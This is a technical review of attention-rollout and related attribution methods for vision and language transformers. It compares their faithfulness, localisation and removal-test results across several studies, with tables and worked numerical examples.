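Achtibat and colleagues attribute the checkerboard patterns in rollout-based maps to the coarse patch grid. On ViT-Base, each score covers 16 by 16 pixels.

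Even a perfect patch map loses overlap at the edges of an object that doesn't line up with the patch grid. A square object of 64 by 64 pixels that lines up with the grid fills exactly 16 patches. Shifted by 8 pixels horizontally and vertically, it touches 25 patches, which cover 80 by 80 pixels. Highlighting all 25 gives an IoU of 4,096/6,400, or 0.64.

Achtibat and colleagues see a checkerboard effect in almost every method they tried on ViT-Base, most strongly in rollout, gradient-weighted rollout and AtMan. Resolution explains the visible blocks, but a checkerboard also needs neighbouring patches with clearly different scores. Isolated high-norm patches could cause some of that contrast, though this is a conjecture.

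They also observe that gradients are noisier in vision transformers than in language models, and suggest that this may be because text is discrete. An image model would therefore start with noisier products, and the zeroing step would turn that noise into a higher background level. None of this can explain the SQuAD result, because text models assign scores directly to tokens and have no patch grid.

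### Background that the model used

Achtibat and colleagues themselves give the main argument for treating some background as real. They write of the Everest example that the model attends to many tokens to reach its conclusion, and that an attribution reflecting its behaviour "will highlight more than just the single accurate answer token". The question was how high the climbers got in 1922, and the model had to produce the next digit of the altitude. To do so, it had to find the right expedition among the others in the article, so the year is obvious evidence even though it isn't part of the answer.

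On the same page they list "Context", "attracts" and "Everest" as irrelevant tokens that CP-LRP wrongly highlights. "Attracts" is plausibly irrelevant, but this is less obvious for "Everest", the subject of the article, or "Context", the label that marks where the passage begins. They judged these words by reading the text and report no test in which they removed them.

Gradient-weighted rollout beat Grad-CAM and AtMan in the same study's removal tests, although it lost to both on IoU. This seems to support the more generous reading, but the removal tests, like the masking tests on images, depend only on the ranking. The result shows that the method's ranking is useful, which could be true even with a large floor of pure noise.

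IoU has the opposite weakness, since a score on "1922" lowers it even if the model would fail without that word.

The two measures also come from different models and tasks. In the removal tests on text, Achtibat and colleagues replaced each removed token's whole vector with zeros, an input the model never saw in training. From the Wikipedia data, they dropped samples for which gradient-weighted rollout or AtMan returned invalid numbers.

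Bousselham's tests of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, apply both kinds of measure to one model. The masking tests used ImageNet, and the localisation test asked each method to find named objects in a different set of photographs:

| Method | Negative test (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | Localisation (a version of IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 47.81 | 25.74 | 0.07 |
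| Grad-CAM on token vectors | 44.42 | 33.50 | 6.97 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 45.71 | 44.92 | 0.19 |
| March 2021 method | 49.13 | 21.15 | 1.94 |
| LeGrad | 51.67 | 17.55 | 25.40 |

The March 2021 method again does better in the masking tests than Grad-CAM applied to token vectors, but worse on overlap. It does better on every measure than Grad-CAM applied to attention, which is closer to the version in the SQuAD comparison. Gradient weighting therefore doesn't always make the measures conflict.

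Bousselham also noticed that every method highlighted certain background regions of SigLIP's images, whatever the text prompt. To correct this, Bousselham made a second map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and blanked every location that scored above 0.8 in it. This is sensible because background that stays highlighted when the target changes is unlikely to be evidence for one target in particular, although the model could still depend on it for every prediction.

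### Subject-verb agreement as a reference

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used a task in which grammar determines the most important word. They had BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 natural sentences. They explained the difference between the two logits so that evidence for the verb in general would cancel out. A parser identified the verb's subject, which served as the reference. As on SQuAD, they scored explanations only for correct predictions.

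They tested no version of rollout. They left out plain rollout because earlier studies had found it inferior and because it isn't specific to one prediction, and they excluded the LRP-based method of December 2020 because it was numerically unstable. They also didn't test the gradient-only method of March 2021. The most similar method they tested is ALTI-Logit, which also multiplies matrices across layers but builds them from the transformed vectors and ties the result to the logit.

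The results are still useful, because they include methods that keep negative values and don't have the floor described above:

| Model | Method | Subject among the top two tokens | Share of positive relevance on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.260 |
| BERT-base | Random | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| GPT2-XL | LRP with constant attention weights | 0.823 | 0.407 |
| GPT2-XL | ALTI-Logit | 0.885 | 0.402 |
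| GPT2-XL | Random | 0.277 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AttnLRP | 0.884 | 0.387 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALTI-Logit | 0.690 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random | 0.241 | 0.127 |

Even the best result leaves 59% of the positive relevance outside the subject. Gradient-weighted rollout is therefore not the only method that peaks in the right place but assigns much of its score elsewhere, and removing the zeroing step wouldn't necessarily produce a clean map. On Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit also gave high importance to the beginning-of-text token, which looks like another effect of an attention sink.

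One of their measures tests an assumption behind the SQuAD comparison. A token counts as correct if its relevance is positive inside the reference, or zero or negative outside it. Random scores reach about 0.50, while AttnLRP reaches 0.382 on Llama-3.2-1B and ALTI-Logit 0.359. Arras and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to expect the sign of the relevance to switch at the edge of the reference. An IoU based on positive values depends on much the same expectation.

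Mistakes in a reference can also look like noise in a method. An earlier benchmark of this kind marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to another one. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT2-small, which measures how highly it ranks the subject, from about 0.60 to 0.81. The parser isn't perfect either, and the model may legitimately use other words that indicate grammatical number, such as "these".

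Rounding errors are another possible cause of the floor, since Achtibat and colleagues computed everything in a 16-bit format and compressed Mixtral's linear weights to 4 bits. Errors with random signs would partly cancel in most methods but add to the floor in a method that discards negative values. However, Arras and colleagues found that using 16-bit instead of more precise arithmetic barely affected their measures. That makes rounding a doubtful cause, though they tested neither 4-bit weights nor the method with the floor.

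### Leave-one-out scores as a reference

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues masked one token at a time in texts from SST and IMDB and recorded the change in the logit of BERT-base's prediction. They used these changes as the reference and computed their Pearson correlation with each method's scores.

Their comparison includes plain rollout but not the gradient-weighted version. Their formula multiplies the attention matrices without mixing in the identity matrix, and they say that rollout ignores residual connections. They may therefore have tested a weaker method than Abnar and Zuidema's.

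| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout's scores have almost no linear relation to the effect of removing a word. Its rank correlation on the small verb-number model was 0.71, but rank and linear correlations aren't directly comparable. A single very high score on a separator token can distort a Pearson correlation, and BERT's rollout maps often have one. This may explain why rollout has a positive removal score on both datasets despite the near-zero linear correlation.

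Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. On IMDB, its removal score is less than half that of AttnLRP or CP-LRP, probably because a long review repeats its verdict. You et al. removed chunks of 16 tokens in that test, which also favours methods that find groups of useful words. Their correlation wouldn't detect a uniform background in the scores either, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

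The study also weakens the case for using AttnLRP's cleaner maps to decide what counts as noise. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two small networks that compute the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's explanations of them had a correlation of only 0.79.

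### How to separate error from use of context

A better test would need passages in which the role of every word is known. An example is "Anna was born in Oslo. Ben was born in Lima. The museum opens at nine," followed by the question "Where was Ben born?" An experimenter could generate thousands of such passages with invented people and places, so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

The target score would be the logit of "Lima" minus that of "Oslo". The experimenter would replace one group of words at a time and always leave the answer in place:

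- **Linking words.** Replacing "Ben" in the passage with another name should lower the target score sharply if the model uses the name to find the answer.
- **Competing words.** Replacing "Oslo" with an ordinary word tests whether it counts against the answer. If it does, a positive attribution has the wrong sign.
- **Filler.** Replacing the museum sentence with another of the same length should change almost nothing. If it does, any score on that sentence is error.

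Replacing whole groups of tokens partly avoids the problem of redundancy, and natural replacements keep the text closer to what the model saw in training. Comparing the measured effects with the scores would then show how much of the background reflects real use of context.

The same passages could also identify the source of the rest. If the floor comes from setting negative products to zero, it should be as high on the filler as anywhere else. Averaging the heads before setting negatives to zero should then lower the floor of a single 32-head layer to less than a fifth of its original level, if the noise is independent between heads. If multiplying the layers' maps makes the floor worse, adding them instead should reduce it, most of all in deep models. An attention sink would produce high scores at the same few positions whatever the question, while high scores that reflect real evidence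 should move when the question changes from Ben to Anna.

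## Changes to heads, layers and token contributions, 2020–2026

Since 2020, researchers have changed almost every part of the rollout formula, including the weights in each layer's map, the influence of each head, the choice of layers and the use of gradients. Some of the resulting methods no longer multiply maps across layers. The researchers who proposed each change ran most of the tests themselves, and several tests cover only images.

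### Token contributions in place of attention weights

To account for the value vectors that attention maps leave out, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures the length of the vector that each token adds:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector at position j multiplied by the layer's output matrix. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.07, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 scores 0.5. When a layer has several heads, the method adds their vectors before measuring the length, so opposite contributions cancel.

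*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends this single-layer score to the whole model. It includes normalisation steps and residual connections in each layer's score, measuring the residual connection's share instead of fixing it at one half as rollout does. It then multiplies the layers' maps, as in rollout.

ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), also multiplies maps but takes the direction of each contribution into account. If yᵢ is the layer's output at position i and tᵢⱼ is the part that comes from position j, the score before normalisation is

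max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖)

where the length of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. Suppose three tokens contribute (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (−0.2, 0.1), which add up to an output of (1, 1). Their lengths are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3, so a map based on length gives the third token 12.5% of the total. ALTI gives it nothing, because the output without it would be (1.2, 0.9), which is slightly longer than the output with it.

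*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) writes every vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries these parts through all the layers to the classifier instead of making a separate map for each layer. Each part raises or lowers the logit of a class, so the explanation is class-specific and can include negative evidence.

All three methods came from research on text. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) tested them on image classifiers: EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, and a ViT-Base trained on bone X-rays. The removal tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 X-rays. The researchers took patches out of the input instead of painting over them, and kept the positions of the remaining patches, so the input contained no artificial grey squares.

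The methods that use rollout did not match the March 2021 version of gradient-weighted rollout. On ViT-Base, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and scored worse than random ones, although ALTI was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished only on EVA Large. Mehri and colleagues attribute the vanishing scores to repeatedly multiplying small numbers. A row that adds up to 1 can't vanish, so the missing weight was probably on the CLS token, which image maps leave out. Measuring contributions more accurately within each layer evidently helps little if they are lost when the layers are combined.

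### Adding and skipping layers

The proposed solution is to add instead of multiply. Let A(l) be the map that an attribution method produces when the vectors entering layer l serve as its input. With L layers numbered from 0, the two versions are

PLUS = A(0) + A(1) + … + A(L − 1)

SkipPLUS = A(m) + A(m + 1) + … + A(L − 1), with m = L/2, rounded up

PLUS adds attribution maps across layers without multiplying them. In a 12-layer model, SkipPLUS uses only layers 6 to 11. Both can be combined with almost any attribution method. GradSAM, from 2021, is the same as applying PLUS to gradient-weighted attention maps.

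PLUS counts scores for positions after layer 1 as scores for input tokens, which is the mistake rollout was designed to correct. In the two-layer example used to introduce rollout, the full product gives CLS, a and b scores of 0.38, 0.315 and 0.305. Layer 2 alone, which scores positions after layer 1, gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. PLUS adds the two rows and gets 0.98, 0.415 and 0.605, so b now ranks clearly above a.

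It seems to do little harm on images, perhaps because a patch's position still holds mostly information from that patch and its surroundings. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat every other method by a wide margin on every measure, except that another method was slightly ahead on EVA Large when patches were inserted in order of their scores. It also agreed best with hand-marked object outlines. The March 2021 method did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large. Mehri and colleagues report these results in charts, not a table of scores.

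The result is less independent than it looks because Fayyaz and Pilehvar, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on GlobEnc and DecompX, and because the team chose the middle layer as the starting point after comparing every possible starting layer. The best starting point may therefore differ for other models. The team left text to future work, and the assumption that positions keep their own content is riskier for text.

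*FocusViT* (2026) uses a faithfulness check to decide whether each layer enters the map, instead of always starting in the middle. It multiplies attention by class-specific gradients and gives each head its own weight. The paper reports better faithfulness and sparser maps than existing methods on images, but describes its robustness and class sensitivity only as competitive. If the check that selects the layers resembles the final faithfulness test, some of the improvement in faithfulness comes from selecting and evaluating the maps by similar measures.

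### Weighting whole heads

Instead of averaging all heads equally, *GMAR* gives each head a weight proportional to the size of its gradients:

wₕ = ‖Gₕ‖ / Σₖ ‖Gₖ‖

Gₕ contains the gradients of the predicted class's logit for head h. Its size is either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Two heads with sizes 3 and 1 receive weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weight applies to the whole head and is never negative, so a head that mostly lowers the logit can still receive a large weight.

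The published update also differs from rollout in a less obvious way. It is R ← RW + αI, where W is the weighted map of the next layer and α sets the strength of the residual connection. After two layers this gives

W₁W₂ + αW₂ + αI

Rollout's expansion also has a term for W₁ alone, which represents content that moved in layer 1 and then stayed in place. The printed formula omits that term and, if the layers are numbered from first to last, multiplies them in reverse order. The code may differ from the printed formula.

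The test used a ViT-Large fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. *GMAR* improved the deletion score (lower is better) from 12.17 to 10.62 with L1 weights, but the insertion score (higher is better) only from 11.97 to 12.15. The model became more confident when given only the highlighted parts for 56.1% of images, up from 46.2%. Grad-CAM reached 65.8% on that measure and had the best deletion score, while plain rollout beat Grad-CAM on insertion.

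The same three researchers later tested GMAR on four sizes of Vision Transformer, and the improvement over rollout disappeared. GMAR was slightly worse than rollout in six of eight deletion and insertion comparisons and never better by more than 0.002.

### Selecting or learning heads for question answering

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, use a single attention head to explain a model's answers. To find this head, they took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, had a Llama 3 model write a passage for each, and changed the answer in the passage. For example, one passage might place the Space Needle in New York, so a model that answers "New York" must have copied it from the passage. They then ran the model on a corrupted version of the question and passage, inserted the output of one component from that run into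 the normal run, and recorded the probability of the passage's answer.

Replacing about ten heads was enough to lower that probability below 5% on average. From the important heads, the researchers chose the one whose attention over the passage was most concentrated. Their method, AttnAttrib, uses that head's attention as the model generates its answer, finds the sentence with the highest attention for each answer token, and ranks the sentences. It needs no backward pass and doesn't combine layers.

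Basu and colleagues tested AttnAttrib on three question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and NQ-Swap. It did better than input gradients, a search for the most similar sentence, and asking the model for its source. On HotpotQA, they report an F1 score about 20% higher than these alternatives. They did not test rollout. Scoring whole sentences also hides background noise, because a stray score on another word in the right sentence does not count as an error.

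Another of their findings raises doubts about AttnAttrib's faithfulness. In a second set of passages, they replaced the answer with something unrelated, such as a dash, so that the model answered from memory. The selected head still attended strongly to the replacement. AttnAttrib could therefore identify the dash as the source of an answer, such as "Seattle", that the model gave from memory. The head seems to attend to the position where the answer should be, whether or not the model uses the text there.

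Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to trust each head. For a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, their method AT2 computes

score(s) = Σₗₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that the generated text pays to s in head h of layer l, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient. Suppose one head gives the answer 0.3 and a full stop 0, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.6. Averaging the heads ranks the full stop first, with 0.3 against 0.175. With coefficients of 2 and 0.1, the answer scores 0.605 and the full stop 0.06.

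To learn the coefficients, the researchers randomly hide each source with probability one half and measure how likely the model still is to produce its original response. They fit θ to maximize the correlation between that likelihood and the summed scores of the remaining sources. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After training, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed.

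On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently beat average attention and input gradients in removal tests on question answering and summarisation. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to dozens of removals for each response. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that the useful heads are similar across tasks. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the models' answers.

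AT2 is trained to predict the effect of removing text, and the tests measure that effect on new examples. The results are therefore good evidence that its scores predict what removing text will do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare AT2 with either form of rollout, so the size of any gain over rollout is unknown.

### Using gradients differently

LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, treats the gradient itself as the explanation and adds the results over layers. In simplified form, its map is

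Σₗ meanₕ((∇Aₗ)⁺)

Unlike gradient-weighted rollout, the formula doesn't multiply by the attention weight, so a token can't score highly just because it attracts attention. Each term also contains only one gradient, so rescaling the logits leaves the ranking unchanged, which isn't true of gradient-weighted rollout.

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, keep the multiplication but steer it with a Grad-CAM map. They rescale the Grad-CAM scores of the patches to run from 0 to 1, call the result d, and set d to 1 for CLS. Each layer's entry is then

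Tᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ / Σₖ Ãᵢₖ dᵢ dₖ

where à is the average attention map plus the identity. The factor dᵢ appears in every term of the row and cancels, as the researchers noticed when a version without it gave identical results. Only the importance of the token that supplies the content matters.

In the two-layer example, the CLS row of layer 2 is (1.2, 0.2, 0.6) after adding the identity. Plain rollout normalises this to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If d is 1 for CLS and a but 0.25 for b, the row becomes (1.2, 0.2, 0.15), which normalises to (0.77, 0.13, 0.10). Token b's weight falls from three times a's to three quarters of a's, and the same correction applies in every layer.

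The researchers compared explanations of 800 images drawn evenly from 200 ImageNet classes:

| Method | ViT-Tiny, deletion | ViT-Tiny, insertion | ViT-Base, deletion | ViT-Base, insertion | ViT-Large, deletion | ViT-Large, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.187 | 0.533 | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.564 | 0.694 |
| GMAR | 0.185 | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.565 | 0.686 |
| December 2020 method | 0.162 | 0.542 | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.609 | 0.632 |
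| Grad-CAM | 0.211 | 0.494 | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.383 | 0.795 |
| LeGrad | 0.165 | 0.550 | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.343 | 0.805 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.200 | 0.510 | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.398 | 0.798 |

Decision-Aware Attention Propagation improves greatly on rollout for the two larger models, but Grad-CAM alone scores nearly as well. The ablations also suggest that most of the gain comes from the Grad-CAM map. One test kept only the top tenth of patches and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained. On ViT-Base, 27.3% remained with plain rollout, 62.9% with rollout multiplied by the Grad-CAM map once at the end, and 63.3% with the full method. Applying the map in every layer mainly concentrates the score on fewer patches, with 35.8% of it on the top tenth instead of 27.6%.

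The comparison with rollout reverses on the smallest model, ViT-Tiny. Jo and colleagues suggest that this model's attention is less reliable, but Grad-CAM also does worse than plain rollout on it, so a method that depends on Grad-CAM could be inheriting its errors. Plain rollout also clearly beats the December 2020 method on ViT-Large, so adding gradients does not always improve the map.

LeGrad's results here are better evidence than the tests in its own paper, because they come from researchers with a competing method. LeGrad beats Decision-Aware Attention Propagation on deletion for every model size, including the ViT-Small left out of the table, and is close or ahead on insertion.

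Jo and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when it explains the runner-up class instead of the predicted one. Plain rollout and GMAR both scored 0.000, where zero means identical rankings. Rollout always scores zero because it doesn't use the class. GMAR's score means that using gradients only to weight heads barely makes the explanation class-specific.

### Explaining generated text

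Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, designed a method called MACS for decoders. For each input token, it takes the strongest attention from any head in each layer and multiplies these values over the layers:

Cᵢ = Πₗ (α maxₕ aₗₕ(i) + 1 − α)

With α = 0.8, a layer that gives the token no attention contributes a factor of 0.2 instead of zero, so one such layer can't reduce the score to zero. MACS divides attention to words the model has already written equally among the input tokens. It multiplies values for a single token rather than whole matrices, as rollout does, so it doesn't track information that reaches the output through other positions.

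Multiplying the factors across layers makes the map very selective. Suppose one token's strongest attention is 0.3 in every layer of a 32-layer model and another's is 0.2. Their factors are 0.44 and 0.36 per layer, so the first token's final score is about 600 times the second's. This suppresses weak background, but it would suppress useful secondary evidence just as strongly.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) measures how highly a method ranks the answer tokens. The removal score compares how similar the output stays to the original after hiding the highest-ranked tokens and after hiding the lowest-ranked ones. Higher scores are better on both measures.

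| Method | AUC-PR | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Plain rollout again barely beats random scores at finding the answer, although it does better than AtMan in the removal test. The AUC-PR figures need some caution because, for each question, the researchers counted only the generation step at which a method's map best matched the answer. MACS produces a new map for every generated token, so it has many chances to match the answer, while AtMan produces one map for the whole response. A user who doesn't know the answer also couldn't select the best step. The removal test is fairer because it normally averages the maps over all steps, and MACS and AttnLRP are practically equal on it.

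In the ablations, taking the strongest head gave an AUC-PR of 0.601, compared with 0.570 for averaging the heads and 0.443 for taking the minimum. Setting α to 1, which removes the floor of 0.2, lowered the score to 0.546, but values of 0.2 and 0.5 made almost no difference. Dividing up the attention to earlier output had no measurable benefit on these short answers.

MACS also needs little extra memory. Generating summaries of news articles took 16,088 MB alone, compared with 17,998 MB with MACS (12% more), 24,112 MB with AttnLRP (50% more) and 42,649 MB with rollout (165% more). The paper lists these increases as 11%, 33% and 62% because it divides the extra memory by each method's total instead of by the memory needed for generation alone. The rollout figure excludes articles for which memory ran out.

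Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, is closer to gradient-weighted rollout than its formula suggests. For input token i in one layer, the score is

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ꜀ g꜀ λᵢ vᵢ꜀)

Here g꜀ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to channel c of the attention output, vᵢ꜀ is the same channel of token i's value vector, and λᵢ is token i's attention weight. Since the attention output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ꜀ g꜀ vᵢ꜀ is the gradient of the logit with respect to λᵢ. The score is therefore attention times gradient with negatives set to zero, as in the 2021 method.

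Grad-ELLM combines the scores of selected layers without multiplying matrices, and it replaces the softmax weights with query-key scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. Avoiding the multiplication should reduce accumulated background, but the rescaled scores may add some, because a token with a softmax weight near zero can receive a substantial weight.

The paper also contributes a fairer removal test. An existing test, Soft-NC, removes each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives high scores to everything removes more text and appears more faithful. On film reviews, Soft-NC removed an expected 62 words for Grad-ELLM but only about 20 for most gradient methods. Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value such as 0.3. This preserves the ranking of tokens and makes every method remove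 the same expected amount of text. A test like this would suit gradient-weighted rollout, because its many small background scores would no longer make it appear more faithful.

Under the corrected test, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. DeepLIFT scored 0.887 and 0.517. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on one of the five datasets, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. On the other four, it averaged 0.550, behind last-layer attention (0.567) and a method that blanks out value vectors (0.568). In the companion test, which keeps the highest-scored tokens, several simpler methods did better than Grad-ELLM on both models.

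### Question answering and independent tests

AttnAttrib, AT2 and MACS have been tested on questions whose answers appear in a passage, and Grad-ELLM has been tested on yes-or-no questions. The published tests of SkipPLUS, FocusViT, GMAR, LeGrad and Decision-Aware Attention Propagation described here cover images, and LeGrad's include models that match images with text. Of the methods tested on question answering, only MACS has been compared with plain rollout, and none has been compared with gradient-weighted rollout. It is therefore unknown whether any of them would match the accurate peak of gradient-weighted rollout on SQuAD and also overlap more with the answer.

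Barekatain and Glocker had no method of their own to promote. They compared Gildenblat's gradient-weighted version with Grad-CAM on 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. They used four types of vision transformer, among them DeiT, DINO and Swin. Each cell gives Grad-CAM's score first and gradient rollout's second:

| Model | Blood cells, deletion | Blood cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
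|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

Grad-CAM wins ten of the paper's 16 comparisons, gradient rollout wins five, and one is a tie. These figures don't support the paper's claim that Grad-CAM is consistently better. Gradient rollout has the better deletion score for ViT and Swin on both datasets, and the difference is large for blood cells. The choice of method thus depends on the model, which fits the results of Jo and colleagues on ImageNet.

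Grad-CAM's advantage is clearer in the heatmaps. Barekatain and Glocker describe gradient rollout's maps as scattered and often highlighting irrelevant background, while Grad-CAM on DINO outlined cells and lesions well. They didn't test plain rollout, so their results don't show whether gradients improved on it. The results also don't apply to the repairs, because the test used Gildenblat's version of gradient rollout, which predates most of them.

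In industrial inspection, plain rollout did well in Jia and colleagues' wafer study, but only when they replaced the deleted regions with zeros.
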